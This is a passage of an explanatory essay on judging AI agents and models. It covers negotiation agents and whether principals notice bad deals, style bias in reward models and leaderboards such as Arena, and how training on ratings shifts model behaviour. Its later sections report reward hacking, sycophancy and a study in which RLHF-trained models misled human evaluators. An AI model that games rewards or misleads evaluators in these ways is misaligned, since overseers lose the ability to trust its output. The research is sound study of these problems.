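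Warmth could plausibly help in repeated dealings, but the evidence is thin. In the laptop example, warmth costs $20 per completed deal, so it would pay for itself if it raised the chance of one further deal worth $100 by more than 20 percentage points. The repair-shop recipients said they would rather work with the friendlier customer again, but nobody tested whether they would come back. Jeong and colleagues found no sign that tough buyers were less pleasant to deal with.

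The Craigslist experiment and the tournament don't show that warmth works on AI counterparts but fails on human ones, because the Craigslist experiment compared warm wording with blunt wording, while in the tournament wording varied along with strategy, effort and outright abuse. An experiment that sent the same warm and blunt offers to both people and AI agents would be a fairer test.

A third-party rater usually can't tell which of these situations applies. A tenant who is leaving the city has one sum to recover and no reason to protect the relationship, so a blunt letter may be the better choice. A tenant who is moving to another of the landlord's flats has a good deal to lose by sounding cold. If both tenants sent the rater the same two drafts, the right choice would be different for each.

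## Whether people notice a bad deal made for them

A principal who has an AI agent bargain for a laptop may see only the final price, and a price of $400 doesn't show her that a better agent would have paid $380. She still seems better placed to judge the negotiation than a third-party rater, because she pays for the laptop and keeps it. But if principals can't tell good deals from worse ones, their satisfaction is a weak measure of success and may depend more on things they can observe, such as the agent's tone.

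### A market run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared what AI agents achieved with how the people they represented felt about the results. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, ran a week-long classifieds market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agents and gave each person a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

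Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was one where every agent used Opus. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants later met to exchange the goods. They didn't find out which market was real until they had finished a survey about all four.

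The random assignment let Anthropic estimate how much difference the better model made. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item, as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
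| Price paid for the same item, as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because the models could also differ in which deals they pursued. They are still more reliable than the raw averages, which cover different items. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Haiku sellers got $18.84 from Opus buyers, according to dgallitelli, a blogger who read the study's technical appendix. Without adjusting for the items, Haiku would therefore look as good as Opus at selling to Opus buyers.

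### Did the participants notice?

The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that people with weaker agents had no idea they were losing out. Anthropic itself wrote that they "didn't seem to notice". Both claims are based on the survey, in which participants saw their results from all four markets, ranked them, and rated individual deals.

Twenty-eight of the participants who ranked their results had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. If people had ranked the two at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34% of the time, so this isn't good evidence that they noticed the difference.

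The result isn't good evidence that people missed the difference, either. With 28 people, a split has to reach 20 to 8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If 70% of people really preferred what Opus got them, a study this size would detect that preference only 53% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 50 people. The observed 61% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 41% to 78%.

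Even a perfect judge wouldn't always have ranked Opus first. Opus did better on average, but some people probably got a better set of deals from Haiku by luck. Suppose Opus got the better result for 75% of people, and people recognised their better result 75% of the time. The share ranking Opus first would be:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

That is 17.5 people out of 28, almost exactly the 17-to-11 split Anthropic found. The two 75% figures are invented, but they show that fairly observant people could have produced that result.

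Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. These averages could hide a difference because the scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, a strong agent's advantage would move the rating one way when it bought and the other way when it sold. Its average could then stay near 4 even if everyone noticed the advantage.

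The satisfaction ratings are easier to interpret but imprecise. Their p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +0.7 points, and a $2.50 saving might raise satisfaction by only a fraction of a point anyway. Both the rankings and the satisfaction ratings lean slightly towards Opus, so people seem to have detected the difference, but only weakly.

Ordinary customers might be worse at noticing a bad deal, because they wouldn't see three other results for the same goods. They would still notice some mistakes, such as when one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

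Anthropic was also studying its own models, and the participants were employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues. As dgallitelli notes, the company didn't preregister the study or release its data.

### Aggressive instructions

Anthropic varied the quality of the model but not its tone, so Project Deal can't show whether people prefer a pleasant agent to an effective one. It came closest to testing tone through the instructions that participants gave their agents. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. A third asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent adopted it.

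Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not significant.

These results are weak evidence too. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than other buyers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so the data can't rule out that an aggressive style saves a buyer more than having the better model does. Participants also chose their own instructions, so aggressive buyers may have differed from the others in other ways. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how well their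 agents performed.

### What satisfaction measures

The participant who wanted to seem nice might have been happy to accept a lower price in return for more subjective value. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, divided this kind of satisfaction into feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship. They first asked 103 students, negotiation practitioners and members of the public what they valued in their own negotiations, and half didn't mention the tangible terms.

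Curhan and colleagues turned the four categories into a 16-item questionnaire and gave it to 104 business students after a practice negotiation over recycling equipment. The exercise was scored, so the researchers could compare each student's result with those of others in the same role. Students' feelings about their outcome correlated at only 0.25 with their scores. Their feelings about themselves, the process and the relationship did not correlate significantly with their scores.

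If satisfaction and scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 means that the more satisfied of two randomly chosen students would have the better score about 58% of the time. That is close to the 61% in Project Deal, although that figure compares two results for the same person rather than results for different people. The students had bargained for themselves and could remember every offer, so difficulty noticing a bad deal isn't limited to people who let an AI negotiate for them.

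Satisfaction does predict other things that matter. Weeks later, when the students named the people they wanted as teammates in a graded exercise, they favoured counterparts who had left them with higher subjective value. Their own scores made no significant difference. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) found that people who felt better after a first round of bargaining got better economic results in the second. This held after controlling for first-round economic results, so satisfaction wasn't just a sign that someone had already done well.

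Good feelings don't always help, though. *The Dark Side of Subjective Value in Sequential Negotiations* (Becker and Curhan, 2018) notes that their economic benefit had appeared when people negotiated repeatedly with the same counterpart. In the paper's own study, good feelings from one negotiation could harm performance in the next, partly because of pride.

Liking the other negotiator can also raise satisfaction without any difference in the deal. Townsend, Kray and Delecourt (2026) found in *People prefer to negotiate with women* that people liked women more than men as negotiating partners, even when the partners were anonymous. This liking made them more satisfied and more eager to negotiate with women again, although women and men achieved similar economic outcomes. This fits the weaker claim that tone raises ratings when success is equal, but the study compared women with men and didn't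 isolate the effect of their wording.

Satisfaction therefore seems informative, especially about the prospects of a relationship, but it is a poor guide to the price. It may be even less informative when an AI negotiates. The 2010 result plausibly depends on two people getting to know each other and sharing more information the next time. A principal who only reads a summary of the deal hasn't built that relationship, so her satisfaction may not predict better results later.

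### Choosing an AI negotiator

People can also be poor judges of which kind of AI help gets the best results. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. They traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player and earned a bonus based on their gains. Each game offered a different form of help from the same model. An Advisor suggested moves that the player could change, a Coach commented on the player's own plan, and a Delegate made moves without the player's approval. Players could always decline the help.

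| Form of help | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |

The remaining 21% preferred no AI. The changes are relative to groups of people in an earlier study, who achieved 53.7% of the possible gains without AI. Only the Delegate's effect was significant on its own (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10).

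Players who chose the Advisor often said they liked staying in control. In Advisor games, accepted offers created more value when players made them with the AI's help than when they made them alone. But players often didn't ask for suggestions, and when they did, they changed 29% of the AI's proposed offers, more often making the trade smaller than larger.

The preference for the Advisor doesn't show that players chose against their own interests. The Delegate's clearest benefit was to the group, and in the Delegate games, people who never used it to make an offer averaged slightly more than people who did (21.8% of the possible gains against 20.1%). This isn't a fair test of delegating, because stronger bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves. But a player who wanted to keep control had no obvious reason to regret it. Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell players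 that the AI bargained better than people, and they didn't vary its tone. The preference therefore suggests that ratings can reward control more than results, which is a separate problem from rewarding tone.

### What a principal would need to see

The laptop buyer from the previous section, whose limit was $500, knows that she gains $100 if her agent pays $400, but she needs to know more to tell whether the agent did well.

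| What she finds out | What it says about the $400 deal |
|---|---|
| Another shop sells the same laptop for $380 | It cost her $20 more than her best alternative |
| Similar buyers usually paid about $420 | The agent did slightly better than usual |
| The seller would have accepted $390 | The agent won $100 of the $110 available |
| The seller would have accepted $300 | The agent won only $100 of the $200 available |

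The last two rows have the same price and gain, so a principal who doesn't know the seller's limit would have no reason to be happier with one than the other. Curhan and colleagues similarly note that negotiators outside a classroom rarely learn the best deal the other side would have accepted, or what others would have achieved in their place. Without those figures, people tend to compare the result with what they expected. An agent that aims high may therefore get a better price but leave its principal less satisfied, and one that lowers expectations beforehand may do the reverse.

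Completing a deal doesn't prove that an agent bargained well either. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which AI agents run an online business, every model reached agreement in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers. The models differed in how much of the bargaining range they kept, from 0.596 for the weakest to 0.811 for the strongest, on a scale where accepting the first quote scored 0.50. This could be measured because the simulation set each supplier's lowest price. A business owner who saw only a list of signed contracts could hardly tell the models apart.

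*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) instead compares AI agents' results in supply-chain bargaining with a theoretical benchmark, the deal that fully rational parties would have reached given what each side knew. This benchmark works in a designed game, but a tenant or a laptop buyer can't calculate it for a real negotiation.

A principal can check her own alternatives most easily, because she can look up other sellers before accepting. Comparable prices are harder for one person to collect, but a company whose agents make thousands of similar deals could show each customer what others had paid. The seller's limit will usually stay hidden, because a seller who revealed it would lose bargaining power.

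## How reward models and leaderboards absorb style

A developer who wants to train or rank an AI model usually has only many people's preference ratings to go by, not prices or reservation limits. Pooling the ratings cancels out random mistakes but not tastes that many raters share, such as a liking for long answers or bullet points. Those tastes therefore end up in reward models' scores and public leaderboards' rankings.

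### How a reward model picks up style

Developers fit a reward model to N comparisons by minimising the loss introduced earlier. Written out in full, with r(x, y) as the score of answer y to prompt x, it is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected))

The part after the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the rater made. If the two answers have equal scores, a comparison adds 0.69 to the sum. It adds 0.13 if the preferred answer is 2 points ahead and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind, so the comparisons the model gets wrong have the most influence on training.

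Nothing in the loss refers to accuracy or to the rater's reasons. Take a very simple reward model that can detect only whether an answer contains a list, and adds w to the score if it does. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection behind many of the best open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The loss is smallest when the model predicts exactly that frequency:

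σ(w) = 0.655, so w = ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64

This reward model would add 0.64 points for any list, whatever the list said.

The annotators may not have wanted lists. If they had always chosen the more accurate answer, and that answer happened to be the one with the list in 65.5% of these pairs, w would still be 0.64. A real reward model can detect much more than lists, and if it could judge accuracy perfectly, it would gain nothing from counting bullet points. But lists, length and confident words are much easier for a network to detect than factual errors, so a reward model may use them as substitutes for accuracy and depend on style more than the annotators did.

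### Length, formatting and certainty in the ratings

Early work looked at one feature at a time. Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that answer length correlated with raters' choices in preference datasets. Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied expressions of uncertainty and found that training on HH-RLHF, a set of ratings that Anthropic collected, made models more overconfident.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched for features without choosing them in advance. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and, for each pair of answers, subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each difference into a few recurring patterns. A language model described each pattern in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers estimated how much it changed an answer's chance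 of winning when length was equal. They did this for seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

An average of four patterns per pair recovered about two thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. A few short phrases can therefore describe much of what a reward model learns from these ratings, and several of them concern style.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, points |
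|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| Reddit | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |

Raters favoured structured formatting in every dataset that allowed the comparison, but their preference for certainty depended on the subject. PRISM's annotators often discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion, and preferred balanced responses on them. An informal tone also raised win rates on Arena but lowered them in PRISM. Developers often mix such datasets, so the tone a reward model favours may depend on the proportions of each.

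These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused anyone's choice. The HH-RLHF feature, for example, combines honest uncertainty with failure to answer. An annotator can reasonably mark down an evasive reply, but a reward model trained on that choice may learn to penalise every expression of uncertainty, which would be consistent with what Zhou and colleagues found.

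An average can also misrepresent a large minority. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, despite the strong overall preference for lists. A single reward model favors lists for those people too.

### Reward models compared with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models exaggerate human tastes, using pairs of answers designed to differ in only one feature. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate length, lists, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, then rewrote each exaggerated version back into a plain one, so that both answers in a pair were the model's rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the answer that each of four reward models trained on Skywork data scored higher.

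The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than half of pairs, which is worse than chance. The rate was only about 15% for lists, because people's preference for lists was about as strong as the reward models'. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

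The preference for lists therefore seems to come from the raters, while most of the preference for jargon and vagueness arises in the reward model. The training data may have contributed to the latter preference. When only one answer in a Skywork pair contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models turned this slight preference into a strong one.

The reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people in 40.6% of pairs. A comparison of overall rates would have missed this disagreement, because the models and people rewarded flattery at similar rates but in different answers.

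The rewritten answers were often extreme. One said that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", while the plain version said that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure. Ordinary answers differ much less in style, so the experiment is better evidence of which features reward models respond to than of how often those features determine the result of a real comparison.

### Language models as judges

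An LLM judge is a language model that chooses between answers in place of a human rater. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The judges also differed sharply from people on length and vagueness.

Style thus sways LLM judges as well as people, and can sway LLM judges more. In the experiment described earlier, appeals to authority changed a language model's scores much more than people's. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared judges' preferences with concrete measures of alignment, such as those from standardised benchmarks, and found no correlation. Developers have since replaced all three models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, and newer judges may do better. But a developer can't assume that replacing human raters with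 a language model will remove the effect of style.

### Benchmarks for reward models

A good test of a reward model includes pairs in which the better answer is known and the worse one looks better. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models for sensitivity to subtle errors and to style. Even the best struggled to beat chance when style interfered with the correct choice.

A score near chance doesn't mean that these reward models ignored correctness. If style always favours the wrong answer, a reward model that followed style alone would get every pair wrong. At 50%, style outweighs correctness in half of the pairs.

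The older RewardBench has about 3,000 prompts with two answers each. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when developers used them to train an AI model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a successor, *RewardBench 2*, with new prompts written by people, and report that its scores correlate highly with performance after training.

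*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. In every category except ties, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Some of that drop could come from the four-answer format. If a reward model beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time, and the three wrong answers are independent, it beats all three only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

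The benchmark can expose preferences that a developer would not want. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on Arena votes, and it scored 8.9% on the safety cases, where guessing would score 25%. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate among Arena voters by 31 points, so the reward model had learned to favour answers that complied with harmful requests. The benchmark is less useful for diagnosing style, because a reward model that fails a mathematics case may be rewarding a neat layout or may just be bad at mathematics.

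### Removing style while training a reward model

Some developers try to remove the effect of style from a reward model before using it. Lichang Chen and colleagues designed ODIN (2024), which gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and uses only the quality output to train the AI model. They report that this reduces reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving. ODIN addresses length because its designers knew to look for it, but a preference for confident wording could remain in the quality output.

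Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original preference, so the answer with the added feature lost in every new pair. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too artificial. The table compares how often the original and retrained reward models disagreed with people.

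| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose for sycophancy and lists because retraining over-corrected. Before retraining, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, so there was no excess to remove.

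This can happen in the simple reward model from earlier. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs where only one response contains a list, the list wins 655 times. Adding 310 new pairs in which the list loses makes that 655 wins out of 1,310 and brings the weight w to zero. Adding 500 instead makes it 655 out of 1,500, or 44%, and brings w to −0.25, so the reward model now penalises lists even where a reader would want one. To choose the right number of pairs, a developer has to know how much people should value the feature, which they can't learn from the ratings.

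RewardBench scores barely changed after retraining. That is reassuring about side effects, but it also means a developer who looked only at RewardBench would not have noticed the jargon problem or that retraining had reduced it.

A correction works better when there is an independent reason to overrule the raters. Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 Arena votes that most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. The reward model's safety score rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no detectable loss elsewhere. The researchers knew which answer should have won those comparisons, but they would rarely know whether a warm letter should beat a plain one.

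### Style control on leaderboards

In August 2024 the team behind Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena) published a way to adjust its ranking for style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and its counts of headers, lists and bold passages.

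log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each β is the strength of a model, each z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and each γ is the estimated effect of that feature. For length, the difference is:

z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a difference of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, because the same 20-token gap is larger relative to the length of short answers. The regression estimates the strengths and style effects together from the votes, using the same kind of loss as a reward model. The style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by β alone.

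The method works because a model's style varies from answer to answer. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the regression attributes part of A's success to length.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which is ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405 in log-odds. A's answers are typically three times as long as B's, so z is 0.5. If the estimated effect of length is 0.6, length contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the rest is A's adjusted advantage:

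0.405 − 0.3 = 0.105, and σ(0.105) = 0.526

If the two models wrote in the same style, A's lead on Arena's scale would fall from 70 points to 18, and A would be expected to win about 53% of votes. If the style contribution had been 0.5, B would have led after this adjustment.

In the first adjusted ranking, Li and colleagues found that the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had the largest effect of the four features.

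In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 127,000 votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Adjusting for formatting, length, readability, variety of vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 models by at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places.

The individual effects were modest. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise its chance in an even contest from 50% to about 53%. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17% and greater length by 8%. These figures depend on the other variables in the regression, because long answers also tend to have more headers, lists and bold type. Headers raised the odds by 22% when Zilinskas and colleagues tested them alone, by 9% alongside the other formatting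 features, and by 7% in the full analysis. The combined adjustment is therefore more trustworthy than any single estimate for headers.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 family of models. One version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, reached second place on LMArena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it fell to fifth with style control switched on. The publicly released version entered the leaderboard a few days later and ranked 32nd.

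LMArena published over 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced a policy change (quoted in Willison, 2025). Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality users saw elsewhere on early technical problems, and denied that Meta had trained on test questions.

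Style control accounts for little of the gap between the two versions. If they had differed only in length and markdown, the experimental version should have fallen close to the released one after the adjustment, but it fell only three places. Much of its appeal may have come from a cheerful tone and emojis, which the four features don't measure, or Meta may also have changed the substance of its answers. The ranks may exaggerate the gap, since The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often marginal.

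Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the released version 15th of 101 models at the time of its release on an index of benchmark results. The index covers a different set of models, so the two ranks aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the released version may have lost some votes because of its plainer style.

### Controlling for tone

Arena later tried adding tone to the adjustment. In *Sentiment Control*, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of each model's answers on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and the regression also included the number of emojis. After this adjustment, the experimental Llama 4 and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

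This seems to contradict Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's finding that preferred answers, including those from Arena, were slightly less warm than rejected ones, but the two measures differ. Arena's "very positive" label refers to enthusiasm and excitement, while Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky measured whether the first 300 characters sounded like a friend or a stranger. The 64% also comes from comparing answers by different models. Arena observes that recent models had become more expressive, and if they had also become better, some of those wins would be due to quality rather than tone.

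The regression is stronger evidence because it adjusts for each model's overall strength, and positive tone still had a strong effect. However, a model may sound more cheerful on questions it can answer well, and Arena acknowledges that its analysis can't rule out such a link between tone and quality.

### Current practice

Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same approach for its own ratings. *RSI Arena* adjusts for length, headers, list items and bold type, but not for tone. Scale AI also uses style control in its preference leaderboard, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

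In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. These corrections are easier to justify than style control, because being on the left can't make an answer better.

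In June 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard for AI agents, which uses people's responses to the work, such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. A download indicates task success more directly than a vote does, although people also download files that turn out to be useless. Until September 2026, one of the leaderboard's measures credited agents for fixing a mistake after the user had corrected it, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score.

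### When style control removes real merit

Subtracting the effect of style makes sense if style only pleases voters, but it removes some of the model's real merit if style also helps a text succeed. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer longer and more likely to be correct. The regression would then attribute some votes to length that the answer won by being correct.

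Sometimes users ask for a particular style. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time in Arena's data, which Arena suggests reflects prompts such as "Roast me". Adjusting for tone would penalize a model for doing what such a prompt asks. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, treats the presence of citations as a style feature, alongside length and formatting. Citations can make a weak answer look scholarly, but doctors can also use them to check a dose.

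Negotiation shows why more votes don't solve the problem. Suppose raters prefer a warm buying agent to a tough one 60% of the time, and the regression attributes 0.3 of the log-odds to warmth. Removing that contribution again leaves a 53% preference for the warm agent. But in the earlier laptop example, which agent gained more for the buyer on average depended on the buyer's alternatives if the talks failed.

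| Buyer's alternative | Better agent | Effect of subtracting warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Goes without | Warm, by $8 | Removes real merit |
| Pays $440 elsewhere | Tough, by $4 | Removes a misleading advantage |

The messages, the votes and the estimated effect of warmth could be identical in both cases. Only the outcomes differ, and the regression omits them. With millions of votes, an analyst could estimate the 0.3 effect very precisely and still not know whether to subtract it.

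It is reasonable to use a style-adjusted ranking when tone is easy to change. If a one-line instruction can make any agent warmer, a buyer may care more about how well the agents bargain when they sound alike, and can add the warmth afterwards. However, this assumes that changing the tone affects nothing else. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warmer raised their error rates, and that instructions alone sometimes did too.

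If style control mainly removed bias, the adjusted rankings should agree better than the raw ones with independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured capability better. The benchmarks may not test what French voters use chatbots for, so this doesn't prove that the adjustment failed. The researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A model that ranks high in both is a fairly safe choice for someone who wants answers that people like. For a model such as gpt-oss-120b, whose positions in the two rankings differ by 48 places, we can't tell from the votes which position is closer to its real ability.

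## What happens when a model is trained to please raters

Training a model on human ratings makes the kinds of answer that score well more common. A leaderboard that uses the same ratings and favours style misleads its readers, but it doesn't change the models. If the ratings reward both task success and persuasive tone, training may improve both, or it may make the model more persuasive but less successful at the task. A short calculation shows how strongly tone and success have to conflict before success falls.

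### Picking the best of 16 texts

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this procedure, known as best-of-N, alongside ordinary RLHF. Let S be an answer's success and T its tone, each measured in standard deviations from the model's average answer. Assume that both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ across the answers the model might write. The reward gives somewhat more weight to tone:

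R = 0.6S + 0.8T

The variance of R is 0.6² + 0.8² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × ρ, or 1 + 0.96ρ. The covariance of R with S is 0.6 + 0.8ρ, and with T it is 0.8 + 0.6ρ. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve lies 1.766 standard deviations above the mean on average, so for the chosen answer:

average S = 1.766 × (0.6 + 0.8ρ) / √(1 + 0.96ρ)

average T = 1.766 × (0.8 + 0.6ρ) / √(1 + 0.96ρ)

| Correlation of success and tone | Change in success | Change in tone |
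|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.45 | +1.60 |
| 0 | +1.06 | +1.41 |
| −0.5 | +0.49 | +1.22 |
| −0.75 | 0 | +1.17 |
| −0.8 | −0.15 | +1.17 |
| −0.9 | −0.57 | +1.25 |

Picking on success alone would raise success by 1.77 in every row. With no correlation, the preference for tone therefore removes 40% of the possible improvement, but the chosen answer is still much better than average. Success falls only when ρ is below −0.75, because 0.6 + 0.8ρ is then negative. Picking from more answers doesn't change this threshold, but it increases the loss below it. At a correlation of −0.8, success falls by 0.09 with 4 answers and by 0.21 with 100.

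RLHF switches from raising average success to lowering it at the same value of ρ. It balances a higher reward against staying close to the original model. Under these assumptions, the best balance shifts average success by β × (0.6 + 0.8ρ), where β is how hard the training pushes for reward. Increasing β makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't change which one it is.

With other reward weights, a on success and b on tone, success falls when the correlation ρ is below −a/b. It cannot fall if success has at least as much weight as tone. However, the reward's weights can differ from what raters care about. In an earlier example, raters cared twice as much about success as about tone but could see the outcome in only 40% of comparisons, so their ratings implied weights of about 0.63 on success and 1 on tone. Training on a reward model with those weights would lower success at any correlation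 below about −0.63.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer and found that warmth and accuracy can conflict. But a correlation of −0.75 between tone and success is very strong, and would mean that tone accounts for 56% of the variation in success. In Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation tournament, warmth and dominance together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agents' points. That figure compares agents, not drafts by a single model, but it suggests that a preference for tone will usually slow progress without reversing it.

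The calculation also assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that tone relates to success in the same way for extreme answers as for typical ones. One courteous sentence might make a landlord more willing to return a deposit, but a page of courtesies could make the request hard to find. Training that keeps adding courtesy could therefore help at first and later make the answers less effective.

### Wrong answers that people approve

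*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on training and human approval. It compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with checkable answers. The models were small and are now outdated, and later work disputes part of the study.

In the first task, a Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them.

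In the second task, a coding model wrote Python programs. A program was correct if it passed all its benchmark tests, 34 on average. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reasonably imitated their evaluators, ten students who had ten minutes per program and typically checked it with a few simple tests of their own.

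The evaluators didn't know which version of the model produced an answer, and they earned more for correct judgements. The false approvals in the table are the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals |
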